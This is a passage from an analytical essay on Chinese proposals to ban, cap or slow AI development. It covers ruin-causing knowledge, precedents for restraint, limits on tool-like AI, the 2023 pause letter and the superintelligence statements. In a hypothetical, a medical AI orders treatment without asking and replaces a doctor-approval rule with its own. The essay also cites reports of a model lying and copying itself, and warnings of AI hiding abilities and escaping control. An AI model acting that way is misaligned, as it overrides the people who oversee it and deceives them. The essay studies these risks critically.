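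They did agree that the machines of 2017 fell far short of the human brain, and nobody disputed Lin's point about competition. That point weakened Jiang's position the most, since he accepted that AI was now unavoidable for China. He explained his position by citing Einstein, who urged President Roosevelt to develop an atomic bomb because Nazi Germany was working on one, but late in life signed a declaration against nuclear weapons. Jiang thought Einstein had come to see that the bomb was evil in itself and that he had supported it only because he had to.

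The same history suggests that a government calling AI unavoidable should at least find out how close its rivals are, though Jiang did not make this argument. The Americans were racing Germany to build a bomb, and Germany turned out to be nowhere near one. If foreign competition is enough to make a technology unavoidable, Jiang's principle of stopping research at the source would stop very little of the AI research that worries him.

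### Purpose without work

Liu's 2015 article divides worries about AI into three layers: misuse and technical faults, a loss of meaning as people leave every decision to computers, and conscious machines that attack people. The division is the journalist's own, but two years later Jiang expressed a version of the worry about meaning in his answers to audience questions, which Wen Hui Bao printed separately.

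A personnel manager told the panel that her company's solar-panel factory in Hangzhou had brought in robot arms and cut one workshop from more than 300 people to 80. Output per worker had risen, but the remaining workers took less care and often missed faults. Jiang said the change threatened people's sense of worth as well as their jobs. He doubted that existing institutions and morals could support a society in which most people did not work. He thought that people with unlimited time might grow more and more discontented, though others expected them to enjoy themselves or create things.

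At the round table Jiang had also attacked the standard reassurance that new technology creates new jobs. The same experts who say this expect AI to be able to do over 90 per cent of jobs, so he asked whether that figure included the new ones. His question is a good one even if the figure refers only to existing jobs, because a machine that can learn most of those can probably learn most new ones. He then claimed that mass unemployment would permanently destabilise society and finally lead AI to destroy humanity, but he did not explain the last step.

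Another audience member asked whether humans and machines might evolve together. Jiang replied that our sense of who we are depends on memory, and that memory implants are among the first things people discuss when they talk about merging with machines. Someone with implanted memories might no longer know who they were, which Jiang called a gentle way of eliminating us.

None of these harms requires a machine with a mind. A system that nobody would call conscious could cause them by planning the economy, choosing each child's schooling and settling disputes, always as people ask and always better than they could. Zhao shares the fear that life would become empty, but his ban would permit this system because it never examines its own rules. The argument from loss of purpose therefore applies to more AI than Zhao would ban.

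It is less clear that this argument supports stopping research. A hospital can use AI to read X-rays without emptying anyone's life, but the same software might do so if it were put in charge of everything. The harm comes from how much people hand over, which suggests limiting AI's use or reserving some work for humans. Wang and Zhang reach roughly this conclusion. They want people to remain useful in their own right and keep their natural instincts, and they would pursue this through assessment and adjustment.

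Liu Shanya, a co-director of the bioethics centre at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, is more hopeful. In a newspaper column, *人類能逃離存在危機嗎？* (2025), she treats the worry as a chance to reconsider what human life is for. She proposes "contributive justice", her term for the idea that everyone should have a duty to take part in society, and notes that calculators did not put accountants out of work. But she also mentions large AI-related layoffs in the United States, and warns that complete dependence on AI might lead to humanity's decline or extinction. She and Jiang disagree less about the danger than about whether people can adapt to it. Many rich and retired people live well without jobs, which is some evidence that people can adapt, although they do so in a society where most others still work.

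### Knowledge that cannot be withdrawn

Liu Yidong, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute for the history of science, has a more systematic theory. In 1999 he introduced the term 致毁知识, which he translates as "ruin-causing knowledge". In *科技重大风险与人类安全危机*, Liu Yidong (2020) defines it as the core principles and techniques that people could use to make weapons of mass destruction or cause other devastating disasters. His examples are nuclear fission, the chain reaction, recombinant DNA (the technique of joining genes from different organisms) and gene editing. The definition depends on how much damage a military or malicious user could do, regardless of the scientists' intentions.

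He argues from four assumptions:

1. The good and bad effects of the most powerful technologies do not cancel out. Nuclear medicine cannot make up for a nuclear war.
2. Scientific knowledge grows irreversibly. A government can destroy its warheads, but not the knowledge of how to make them.
3. Knowledge tends to lead to use, and the more destructive it is, the more each country fears being without it.
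4. Research feeds on itself and never reaches a natural end, because curiosity, rivalry and capital keep driving it.

From these he concludes that ruin-causing knowledge will go on accumulating, that the chance of a catastrophe will keep rising, and that one must eventually happen unless people change how science develops. The conclusion is stronger than the assumptions allow. If pᵢ is the chance of catastrophe in year i, given that none has happened before, the chance of getting through n years safely is

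(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If the risk of a catastrophe stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of one within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and it approaches certainty over longer periods. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is below 2 per cent. So knowledge can grow for ever without making catastrophe inevitable, provided that defences improve fast enough.

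Liu Yidong spends much of his paper arguing that humanity's defences will not hold. He lists ten weaknesses, including ethics rules that cannot reach every laboratory, hackers and rogue scientists who ignore those rules, and weapons that need no rare materials. He also does not think more conscientious scientists would solve the problem. Otto Hahn was doing responsible research by any normal standard when he discovered fission, and he won a Nobel Prize for it.

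The second assumption also needs some qualification, because building a bomb takes practical skill as well as published physics, and skills fade when nobody uses them. AI fits his claim better than nuclear weapons do, because a trained model is a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run it without knowing how to build one.

His most useful idea is that a ban could work only early on, when nobody can tell that the research is dangerous. By the time the danger is clear, too many people know too much. The scope of a ban causes a similar problem, because nobody will agree to one wide enough to work, and the narrow bans that are easy to agree on are ineffective. Fission shows both difficulties. Forbidding physicists to fire neutrons at uranium in the early 1930s would have seemed absurd. By the time a bomb was plausible, laboratories in several countries had repeated Hahn's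 experiment.

Liu Yidong proposes a test rather than a list of forbidden experiments. People should develop a technology only if they can control its harmful effects, however large its benefits. In high-risk fields, which he says include synthetic biology, gene editing and strong AI (he does not say whether he means general AI or AI with a mind), a national or international authority would license individual experts. Every published result would carry a code showing that its author had a licence, and software would help to delete results without a valid code. Anyone who broke the rules would be permanently barred from working or publishing in the field. Licensed researchers could still build strong AI under these rules.

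He also suggests slowing or pausing high-risk technologies while experts disagree about them, because humanity has a long future and can wait a few decades. He argues that if the pessimists are wrong, a pause only delays progress, but going ahead when the optimists are wrong may leave no chance to correct the mistake. That is a good reason for caution when extinction is a serious possibility, but delay can also harm people. His list includes recombinant DNA, and a delay of a few decades would have kept several vaccines, and insulin made by engineered bacteria, from people who needed them.

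He blames the danger largely on the Western market economy, which he says sacrifices safety to competition. But rivalry between states seems to be enough to create such dangers, since the Soviet Union built hydrogen bombs and ran a huge secret biological weapons programme with almost no market economy.

Liu Yidong's colleague Wang, summarising his earlier work, says AI adds to the problem in two ways. It could threaten people before it surpasses them in every respect, and it could itself produce ruin-causing knowledge. Wang mentions a method that used AI to find nearly 6,000 previously unknown viruses. He also says the danger need not involve self-awareness. He regards the idea of a machine becoming self-aware and deciding to rule humans as more philosophical than scientific, and worries about a machine that can set its own goals.

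Liu Yidong kept to his view after ChatGPT appeared. In *底线思维与科技审度* (2024), he calls the recent surge an AI "outbreak" and says the response to it is weak. He recommends planning for the worst case so that disagreement among experts does not block a decision. He also wants to build a world centre of science faster, which is hard to reconcile with a pause unless the science done there is very different from today's.

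### Has restraint worked before?

Jiang, Liu Yidong and Wei Hui all appeal to precedent, but the precedents point in different directions.

| Technology | Attempt at restraint | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Einstein and other scientists called for abolition | Nine states have them, but none has used one in war since 1945 |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists paused some experiments, then met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on safety rules | Research resumed under the rules |
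| Human cloning | Many countries outlawed it | Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person |
| "Three-parent" babies | The United States barred the technique | An American team used it in Mexico, and a baby arrived in 2016 |
| More dangerous bird flu viruses | The United States suspended funding | Officials approved such experiments again in late 2018 |

The ban on human cloning is Wei Hui's model and the clearest success, but it is also the case least like AI. No army needs cloned people and no company would earn much from them, so governments gave up little by banning cloning. Asilomar worked partly because scientists only had to accept a short pause and then rules under which they could continue their work, so it is a precedent for slowing AI rather than capping it.

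Liu Yidong uses the baby born after treatment in Mexico to show that a ban in one country moves the work elsewhere. He describes the case as gene editing, although the doctors moved a nucleus from one egg to another and edited no genes. A Chinese case would have suited him better. In 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. This went against Chinese rules, and an international summit in Washington had urged caution three years earlier. A court sent him to prison, and no wave of imitators has followed.

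Whether that counts as failure depends on the technology. Liu Yidong says that making a discovery once is the same as making it a hundred times. This is true of a recipe for a deadly virus, which can spread over the internet. But one illegal birth does not endanger the species, so a law that prevents most such births largely succeeds. AI is like the virus recipe if a single system could do irreversible harm or if someone could leak it. If the harm builds up through wide use, as in Jiang's argument about purpose, an imperfect ban could still do a great deal of good.

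Lin answered the nuclear precedent by arguing that humanity has invented weapons of mass destruction and survived. He added that earlier extinctions came from changes in the environment, not from the actions of one species. Humanity's survival is weak evidence, because nobody would be left to report its extinction. Liu Yidong attributes that survival to luck and points to crises and accidents that nearly started a nuclear war. These are better evidence than survival alone, but they can also show that people and procedures stopped a war in time.

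Autonomous weapons are the closest precedent to AI and the least encouraging. Wang recounts that in July 2018 about 2,400 researchers from more than 90 countries signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Two months later, at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, five countries that were developing fully autonomous weapons (Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia) opposed formal negotiations on them, and the meeting produced only non-binding recommendations.

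## What would it mean to keep AI a limited tool?

A government that doubts it can stop AI research might still restrict what researchers build. Several Chinese authors propose such limits, which would allow useful machines but not machines with minds or machines that take over too much human work. They set the limit in different places, and some are vague about where it lies.

### Acting before the danger appears

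He Huaihong, an ethicist at Peking University who contributed to the Berggruen volume, gives a reason for setting limits early in *基因工程的伦理动机与消极后果预防* (2020), though the paper is about genetic engineering rather than AI. Because new technologies develop fast and their effects are hard to predict, he wants ethical scrutiny to begin sooner, by examining why people want a technology and what it might lead to. He cautions that idealistic aims, especially perfectionist ones, may not produce good results. He also thinks scientists' self-discipline is not enough and wants governments to strengthen legal supervision.

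If the effects are hard to predict, asking people to predict them better is of limited help, but anyone can ask about motives before there are any effects. One hospital might buy an AI to shorten the wait for scans, and another might buy the same software to get rid of its radiologists. The two will probably extend it in different ways. But motives are a poor guide to accidents and to misuse by others, as Hahn's discovery of fission showed.

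The argument for acting early applies to AI too, but a law on AI would be harder to write. A law on gene editing can ban altering and implanting a specific physical thing, such as a human embryo. AI has no equivalent object, so the law would have to describe the kind of machine it forbids.

At a conference in Wuzhen in November 2022, industry experts also urged regulators to set ethical boundaries before AI advanced further, but they did not define those boundaries precisely. Zhu Shiqiang, the director of the research institute Zhejiang Lab, said that AI should ideally become a sharp knife that is useful to people but never harms them (China Daily, 2022). The edge that makes a real knife useful can also injure people. A knife is fairly safe mainly because it does nothing until somebody picks it up, and an AI that can act on its own lacks this safeguard.

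### Wei Yidong's middle state

Wei Yidong, a philosopher at Shanxi University, recommends AI that only imitates a mind. It would behave in a more human and more ethical way, but would not be alive or conscious. This is the middle kind in his classification of AI by mind, which uses the word 魅, originally meaning a goblin or spirit and now also charm.

Wei doubts that a purely physical machine could become conscious by itself, because it lacks the genes and culture through which human intelligence evolved. Even if one did, he argues, people could judge this only by its behaviour, and philosophers have not settled how to know whether another being has a mind. He also thinks a self-aware machine would very probably cause people more trouble. He concludes that nobody needs to build conscious AI, since middle-state AI, or specialised systems joined into a "so-called general" one, is enough for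 society. He says people should strictly restrict conscious AI "when necessary". This is weaker than Zhao's prohibition, since Wei does not say what would make restriction necessary.

Wei is also unclear about how to stay in the middle of the range, between simple perception at the low end and human-like thinking, including creativity, at the high end. One design he favours is the neuromorphic system, which copies the way neurons fire. He repeats the claim that such systems could achieve true general intelligence and adapt to unexpected events by themselves. But if consciousness depends on how brains work, copying a brain closely may be the most likely way to create it by accident. He says at one point that nobody knows whether conscious AI is physically possible, and at another that it is very likely achievable.

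Another of his suggestions comes closer to Zhao. Wei describes AI as "semi-creative", meaning roughly that it can generate and recombine material but lacks full human creativity. He thinks that making this a condition would discourage people from designing an AI that can refer to itself. To control such systems he suggests a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter secretly. A record of this kind could show afterwards that a medical AI had changed a prescription without permission, but it would not prevent the change. (Wei also confuses the tokens of a language model, which are fragments of text, with the tokens on a blockchain. They have little in common except the name.)

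In a footnote, Wei cites reports that OpenAI's o1 model lied and copied itself, and warns that a general AI might hide its abilities and escape human control. Yet he holds that today's AI has no mind. If the reports are right, his limit permits machines that can do some of what he fears from conscious AI, which is a more serious difficulty for his proposal. He responds by asking for stronger human supervision, which is sensible but is a different safeguard from keeping machines unconscious.

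### What people should still do themselves

Wang and Zhang, philosophers at Dalian University of Technology, are less worried about AI developing a mind. They think people who fear that AI will rule humanity have turned it into a god. They say AI imitates only part of the brain's left hemisphere, which they link to slow, deliberate reasoning. They attribute intuition and imagination to the right hemisphere and the limbic system, and say AI cannot replace these even in principle.

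This is the weakest part of their paper. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whom they cite, distinguished fast from slow thinking but did not assign one to each side of the brain. Neural networks are also often good at the fast kind. A program that recognises a face, or picks out a promising move in Go without listing its reasons, is doing something much closer to intuition than to working through a proof.

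Wang and Zhang's argument about work doesn't depend on this theory of the brain. They retell the story of Cook Ding, a butcher in the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi* who carves oxen so skilfully that the work is good for his body and mind. Suppose someone invents a smart knife that sees every joint and cuts better than he does. Wang and Zhang object that the knife would be expensive, somebody would have to repair it, and farmers would have to send their cattle to a central slaughterhouse. They add that it would take away work that made the butcher's life better. If the knife became cheap, the other objections would disappear, but this one would remain.

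Wang and Zhang are therefore asking what a technology does to its users as well as whether it works. They say people should prohibit an invention that damages human nature or dignity and harms society and the environment. According to Song's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, many Chinese philosophers similarly consider AI unnatural and think that respect for natural ways of life should guide and sometimes suppress it. Wang and Zhang narrow their prohibition, which could otherwise rule out many inventions, by saying that replacing some human abilities is usually good and that the danger is an irreversible decline. Their example is children who become short-sighted after years of looking at screens.

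Their three procedures would work like this:

- **Assessment in advance.** Engineers and ethicists jointly examine each possible direction of research, and decide which may continue and which must stop. Wang and Zhang expect engineers, managers and officials to give more weight to benefits. Scholars in the humanities and the public may care more about morality but miss the main technical problem.
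- **Adjustable governance.** Ethics committees and regulators review risky projects and change the rules as the technology develops, so that AI takes over human abilities gradually.
- **Staged review.** People periodically reconsider how they use AI. They keep some "psychological distance" from it and look for other ways to live and work where necessary.

The first procedure could stop a whole line of research, but Wang and Zhang do not say who would make the final decision when the engineers and ethicists disagree, or how much harm would justify stopping. They do say that a product may be suspect if it brings its maker large profits while users notice no real benefit and must keep handing over personal data and giving up their right to complain. These warning signs would help expose a dishonest company, but a well-made medical AI that doctors and patients like might show none of them and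 still take over more and more decisions.

### A medical AI, step by step

Suppose a hospital buys an AI and keeps improving it.

1. The AI reads chest scans and marks possible tumours for a radiologist to check.
2. The hospital replaces it with a general model that can also read notes, answer questions on any subject and talk to patients.
3. The new AI gains a memory, so it can recall each patient and its own earlier mistakes.
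4. It learns to plan, and can work out several months of tests and treatment.
5. It gains the use of other software, so it can order the tests, change prescriptions and book operations without asking anyone.
6. It notices that a rule requiring a doctor's signature delays urgent treatment, and replaces the rule with one of its own.
7. It becomes conscious.

Hospitals can use an existing general model in step 2. Wang Xingfu (2025) notes in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* that Chinese organisations already use DeepSeek in medicine, education and business.

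| Proposal | First step it would stop | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised tools only | 2 | The model can do many different jobs |
| Wang and Zhang | 2 or 5, depending on use | The AI replaces the doctor's judgement or contact with the patient |
| Zhao | 6 | The AI revises its own rules |
| Wei Yidong | 7, perhaps 6 | The AI is conscious, or can refer to itself |
| He Huaihong's argument, applied to AI | No fixed step | The law requires scrutiny before the hospital or developer goes ahead |

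The specialised-tools rule stops the AI early, but a hospital could get round it by buying one program that reads scans, another that writes treatment plans and a third that places orders, then connecting them. Each would have a narrow job, but together they would do much of what the AI does at step 5. Wei explicitly allows people to join specialised systems in this way. A rule meant to prevent step 5 would have to cover the connected system as well as its parts.

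For Wang and Zhang, whether AI remains a limited tool depends largely on how a hospital uses it. They regard AI as a necessary aid to diagnosis, but say that accurate diagnosis is difficult unless a doctor also has an intuitive grasp of the whole case and an emotional understanding with the patient. They could accept the general model at step 2 if it wrote up notes and gave doctors more time with patients, but would object to it if patients talked only to a screen. An inspector would therefore have to visit the wards, because testing the software in a laboratory would not show how it was being used.

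The hard case for Wang and Zhang is a step-5 system that makes fewer fatal mistakes than doctors. Unlike Cook Ding's ox, a patient has a strong interest in getting the better treatment. Wang and Zhang avoid this problem if they are right that AI cannot match a doctor's intuition. If they are wrong, they have to say how much extra risk patients should accept so that doctors can keep their role.

Zhao and Wei would both allow step 5, at which an AI that is wrong about a drug could change thousands of prescriptions in an afternoon. Wei mentions a "Durkheim test", named after the sociologist Émile Durkheim, which assesses an AI as one member of a network working towards common goals. Such a test might catch the error if it included the pharmacists and nurses who normally notice bad prescriptions. But it would measure how well the AI works with others, and Wei does not require an AI to pass it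 before gaining more autonomy.

### Agents sold as tools

Companies now sell AI agents as assistants for office work and programming. An agent is a program that takes a goal and carries out many steps towards it, and some agents are both general and fairly autonomous. The medical AI at step 5 is one of these, although the hospital may buy it as a piece of equipment, like a scanner.

Some Chinese scholars would still call AI a tool. Tian Haiping (2025), in *人与类人之间的道德前景*, argues that AI agents lack subjectivity and so can never be more than tools. Liu Fangxi (2025), in *自动社会机械大脑*, compares computers with writing, which also stores intelligence outside any one person's head. Unlike writing, computers produce intelligence automatically, but he says this is still the social intelligence of humans.

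Others think AI has already become more than a tool. In *基于道德调节机制的人工智能责任伦理何以可能*, Luo Ao and Li Tao describe it as moving towards a "quasi-subject", because it affects how people perceive moral questions and how they behave. Yang Qingfeng criticises the picture of AI as a single tool that keeps improving, from programmable computers through deep learning to models trained to follow instructions. Yang sees a break where a tool becomes an agent.

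Neither side's definition would help a regulator much. An order to keep AI a tool forbids nothing if Tian is right that an agent remains a tool whatever it does, and people have already broken it if Luo and Li are right. Hou's (2022) survey of Chinese work on AI ethics from 2017 to early 2021, *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, separates whether present AI is a subject from the dangers of future AI that might be one. A rule about tools could avoid both issues by stating what a machine may do without permission.

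Such a rule might require a person to set the task, decide when it ends, and approve any action that is hard to undo. It might also forbid the machine from changing its own instructions or giving itself new powers. The medical AI could then plan treatment at step 4, but at step 5 a doctor would have to approve each prescription and operation. Step 6 would be illegal whether or not the machine was self-aware. This standard is closer to the official Chinese demand for controllable AI than to Zhao's ban.

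This limit would still be hard to keep. Suppose the AI proposes 400 orders a day and a doctor has an hour to check them. She has nine seconds for each, so she will probably approve almost all of them, and the AI will be making the decisions even though she signs the orders. Wang and Zhang warn that people who depend too heavily on computers will increasingly obey AI's decisions. The hospital could hire more doctors to check the orders, but it would lose some of the savings it bought the system to get.

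A rule on use also leaves the model as capable as before. As Wang Xingfu points out, DeepSeek is free and open-source. A hospital can build software that makes the model wait for a doctor's signature, but somebody else can download the same model and use it without that requirement. To prevent that, a government would have to stop developers from training or releasing general models, and the hospital would have to go back to its scan reader.

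## Who asks for AI to be slowed instead of capped?

Zeng Yi would rather slow AI development to gain time than permanently forbid self-aware general intelligence. Unlike Zhao and Jiang, he builds AI, and some of his robots have a simple model of their own bodies. He hopes that a self-aware AI could learn to care about people.

### The six-month letter

Zeng's reasons for signing the March 2023 letter had little to do with self-awareness. He told Shen that companies were all building large models while few people talked about preventing harm, and that a potential danger could become a real one within weeks. He thought convincing fakes were already destroying trust. He also objected to organisations handing decisions to AI, because nobody can hold a tool responsible for them.

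Zeng saw a six-month pause as only a start. He proposed ethical principles, legislation, and technical safeguards, which engineers and lawmakers would keep adjusting to fit one another. Few governments could complete even the legislation in six months. A fixed-length pause would also let a company collect data and buy chips in the meantime, then train its next model as soon as the pause ended, a weakness Zeng did not mention.

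Other signatories in mainland China and Hong Kong spoke to the South China Morning Post for *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. One signatory, Cai, said that people had only a couple of years before AI grew beyond their imagination, and wanted to use that time to coach it to be good. Another, Zhang, hoped for better coordination among the big companies, though he did not agree with the whole letter. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong, said the university would ask students not to use ChatGPT for one semester while it decided on a policy.

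The American academic Gary Marcus signed too, according to NPR's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023). He did not fear that machines would soon improve themselves beyond human control, but was more afraid of "mediocre AI" in the hands of criminals. People who disagree about whether a machine could ever have a mind can therefore support the same pause, which is an advantage over Zhao's ban.

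Some people who saw no need for a pause did mention self-awareness. In early April 2023 the National Business Daily, a Chinese business newspaper, asked several academics about the letter. They reportedly said that GPT-4 only does what people tell it to do and was nowhere near the crucial threshold, self-awareness. One thought machines could never exceed human intelligence, just as nothing can exceed the speed of light. If self-awareness is the only threshold that matters, a model far from it needs no pause, so the idea behind Zhao's cap can also be used to argue against slowing down.

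That argument overlooks the harm a machine without awareness can do. Zhang Weiqiang, who heads AI governance research at the safety company RealAI, agreed that a language model's false statements are technical defects, not signs of self-awareness. But he told Shen that current AI is opaque and easy to fool. His company had just made Meta's new image-segmentation model fail with a few adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes.

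Zeng and his colleagues tried to find out what people in China thought of the letter. By 4 April, 566 people had answered the online questionnaire reported in CLAI and CAIEG's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023). (The initials stand for two research centres where Zeng works.)

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Pause systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% |
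| Pause all research on large models for six months | 5.65% |
| Do not pause | 30.57% |
| A pause would not be effective | 29.51% |

Among respondents who worked on large models, 45.71 per cent opposed the pause, but 81.43 per cent wanted a compulsory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in services to society. Some supporters of a pause asked what people would do if large models gained consciousness or life. Since 92 per cent of the respondents already knew about giant models, they were not a cross-section of China.

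Americans may have been more supportive of a pause. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, on how students at elite Chinese universities see the risks of AI, cites a poll by the research group Rethink Priorities in which 51 per cent of American adults supported a pause and 25 per cent opposed it. The figures are hard to compare because CLAI and CAIEG counted doubts about effectiveness as a separate answer, and some of those doubters might otherwise have said they supported or opposed a pause.

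China Daily's *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) also backed the letter, although, according to its photo caption, leading Chinese technology companies did not want a pause or a slowdown.

### "Better slow than sorry"

By 2026 Zeng was worrying more about superintelligence. On 9 January the People's Daily published a dialogue between him and its commentator Peng Fei on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. In February China Daily ran excerpts from an interview between the two men under a headline that ended "Better slow than sorry".

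Zeng thinks developers can manage familiar problems, such as privacy leaks and disinformation, by attacking a model, strengthening its defences and testing it again. He doubts this would be enough for a superintelligence, because its abilities could turn even a small difference between its goals and human values into a catastrophe. For example, an AI whose goal is to reduce reported crime, rather than crime itself, might do little harm if it only advises one police station, but if it ran a country, it could achieve the goal by making crimes impossible to report.

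Zeng also says that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main current way of teaching AI human values, will probably not work for superintelligence. In this method, people judge a model's answers and developers train it to produce more of the kind they prefer. The published excerpts do not give his reason, but one follows from his remark that people would probably not understand many of a superintelligence's thoughts and actions. People can't reliably reward good conduct if they can't tell what the machine is doing.

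In his argument about an arms race, Zeng says that building a superintelligence might not need international cooperation, but making it safe for all humanity will. A race therefore rewards the part that one company or country can do alone. Zeng wants an effective international institution to coordinate the work, and says that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development. He would build on the scientific panel and the dialogue on AI governance that the United Nations General Assembly set up in August 2025. His plan is far more modest than Zhao's tianxia, but neither the panel nor the dialogue can order a laboratory to stop.

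Zeng's conditions are that developers put safety first, design it in from the beginning, look for as many hazards as possible, and keep safeguards at full strength even if they might make a model less capable. He does not say what result would allow developers to speed up again, so a developer who met these conditions could claim to have slowed down enough, while a critic could always ask for more tests.

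Some of his other remarks suggest a very long delay. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his briefing to the UN Security Council, in which he said that people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect humankind and that giving it one might take decades. In July 2026, according to the news site Guancha, he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that nobody will ever build an AI that is mathematically certain to be safe. If his "solid foundation for safety" required such certainty, the slowdown would be permanent and so amount to a cap. He presumably means a lower standard than proof, but has not specified it.

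Zeng also sounded stricter about present-day AI at the forum. In 2023 he had accepted that AI could help people make decisions, as long as it did not decide for them. Now he said that people should never use it to help them decide, and that it would be a social disaster if they lost control of their own actions, beginning with AI agents. But he still called AI a tool to assist people, so he may have meant only that it should not decide for them.

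### Could a machine learn to care?

Zeng wants AI to remain a tool for now, but his own research is meant to lead beyond tools. His lecture slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, describe a path that starts with a machine perceiving itself. The machine then learns to distinguish itself from others, to understand what they think and feel, and to share their feelings. After that it develops altruism, and finally moral intuition, reasoning and decision-making.

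His group has worked on several of these steps with robots and computer models inspired by the brain:

- **Mirror test (2017).** A robot had to recognise itself in a mirror. A robot can do this by checking whether the movements it sees match those it has ordered its own body to make.
- **Other minds (2020).** The group modelled theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or believes.
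- **Pain (2022).** The group gave a robot a model of pain. Zeng links this line of work to emotional empathy and to what he calls "very initial" altruistic behaviour.
- **Rubber hand (2023).** When people watch someone stroke a rubber hand while feeling the same strokes on their own hidden hand, many start to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. The group reproduced this illusion in a model of how a robot perceives its body.

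Zhao's ban would permit all four projects, because none of these abilities is what Zhao means by reflection. A robot can know which arm is its own without being able to question the rules it follows. The ban would forbid the superintelligence that Zeng imagines as the eventual result if it could examine and remake its own rules.

Zeng has to assume that each step leads to the next, but the step from understanding others to caring about them is doubtful. A good swindler understands what his victim feels without caring about it. In humans, evolution and upbringing usually connect another person's pain with a wish to relieve it, and a machine would need something else to make that connection. If engineers supply it, it is not clear that the machine has become moral "on its own". Zeng takes inspiration from the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming, who taught that people have an innate knowledge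 of good and evil, but a machine has no such knowledge unless somebody provides it.

He must also assume that an AI that became altruistic would stay that way. His slides warn that an AI able to evolve by itself might change its goals, exploit human limitations, and deceive or destroy people without their noticing.

Zhao expects a self-aware AI to delete any ethics that people give it. He has to assume that the AI would see those ethics as foreign. But a mother who thinks hard about why she loves her children does not usually try to stop loving them, and an AI might likewise keep its concern for people.

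Although Zhao and Zeng reach different conclusions, both doubt that outside rules could control such a machine. Zeng can accept that it would delete implanted ethics, because he wants it to develop its own. Zhao could answer that the machine's own ethics might give humans little importance. Zeng partly concedes this in his slides, where he writes that human values must also change if people and living AI are to share a society, and that people may find this harder than aligning AI with human values. Someone who cares as much about human self-rule as Zhao does could object to that change even if the machine were kind.

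During a slowdown, researchers could use weak systems to test whether robots with better models of themselves help others even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, and whether a program free to edit its own values removes the ones its makers chose. Neither result would settle how a superintelligence would behave, but a permanent ban on reflective AI would make the second experiment hard to run.

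### A prohibition with a way out

On 22 October 2025, as reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the organisation behind the 2023 letter released a stronger demand. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions hold:

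1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. "strong public buy-in"

Under this wording, the prohibition cannot end until both conditions are met, but meeting them does not guarantee that it will end. The wording also does not specify who would measure the consensus or which country's public has to agree. China Daily's introduction to the Zeng interview called the prohibition "temporary", which fairly describes its aim, but the prohibition could last indefinitely.

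Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names two Chinese scientists as signatories, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, who both work at Tsinghua University. Yao won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. MIRI reports that Yao has warned that large models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough, a danger he attributes to intelligence, not to self-awareness. Zhang had also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, as had Zeng, but it only asked the world to give priority to the risk of extinction from AI and did not propose a pause.

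The Future of Life Institute describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would therefore cover AI that has this ability but no self-awareness, which Zhao would permit. It would not cover Jiang's imaginary board-game program, no matter how well it could examine and rewrite its own rules.

A similar demand had come from China two years earlier. In *Call for Urgent Regulations on Artificial Intelligence*, Dral and Ullah (2023) asked for an international ban on AI "vastly more intelligent" than the brightest people and human society as a whole. Pavlo Dral, a chemist at Xiamen University, and Arif Ullah, a physicist at Anhui University, both use AI in their research. They posted the paper on ChinaXiv, a Chinese server for research papers, but its place in the Chinese debate is uncertain because they wrote it for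 governments and organisations worldwide and cited none of the Chinese philosophers.

They want the ban to last until people understand the dangers better and have found ways to control such AI. Meanwhile, they want AI to remain a useful tool and an international committee, perhaps under the United Nations, to write binding rules. They compare the ban with those on human cloning and weapons of mass destruction. But their threshold is so high that it would exclude an AI cleverer than any single person but not cleverer than humanity as a whole, even though such an AI might already be hard to control.

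| Proposal | What it would stop | When work could resume |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Dral and Ullah | Superintelligent AI | When people understand the dangers and can control them |
| October 2025 statement | Superintelligence | Not before scientific consensus and public support |
| Zeng in 2026 | Nothing outright | No stop, but safety comes before speed |
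| Zhao | All-capable AI that can reflect on itself | Never |

### Late 2026

By the end of 2026, the heads of two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were calling for slower development, while senior Chinese experts were arguing against it. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. But according to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, the journal did not call for a slowdown.

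The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI published new essays on 30 November, and a panel at a forum in Hong Kong rejected their calls to slow AI down soon afterwards. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gong Ke, who directs an institute on China's AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace. He pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. The comparison also supports Zeng's position, because an airline may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until regulators have certified it, however long that takes.

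Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, put development first and rejects a general slowdown. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Such systems are close to Zhao's reflective AI, so Gao may accept something like a limit at self-awareness, though he spoke of restrictions, not a permanent ban.

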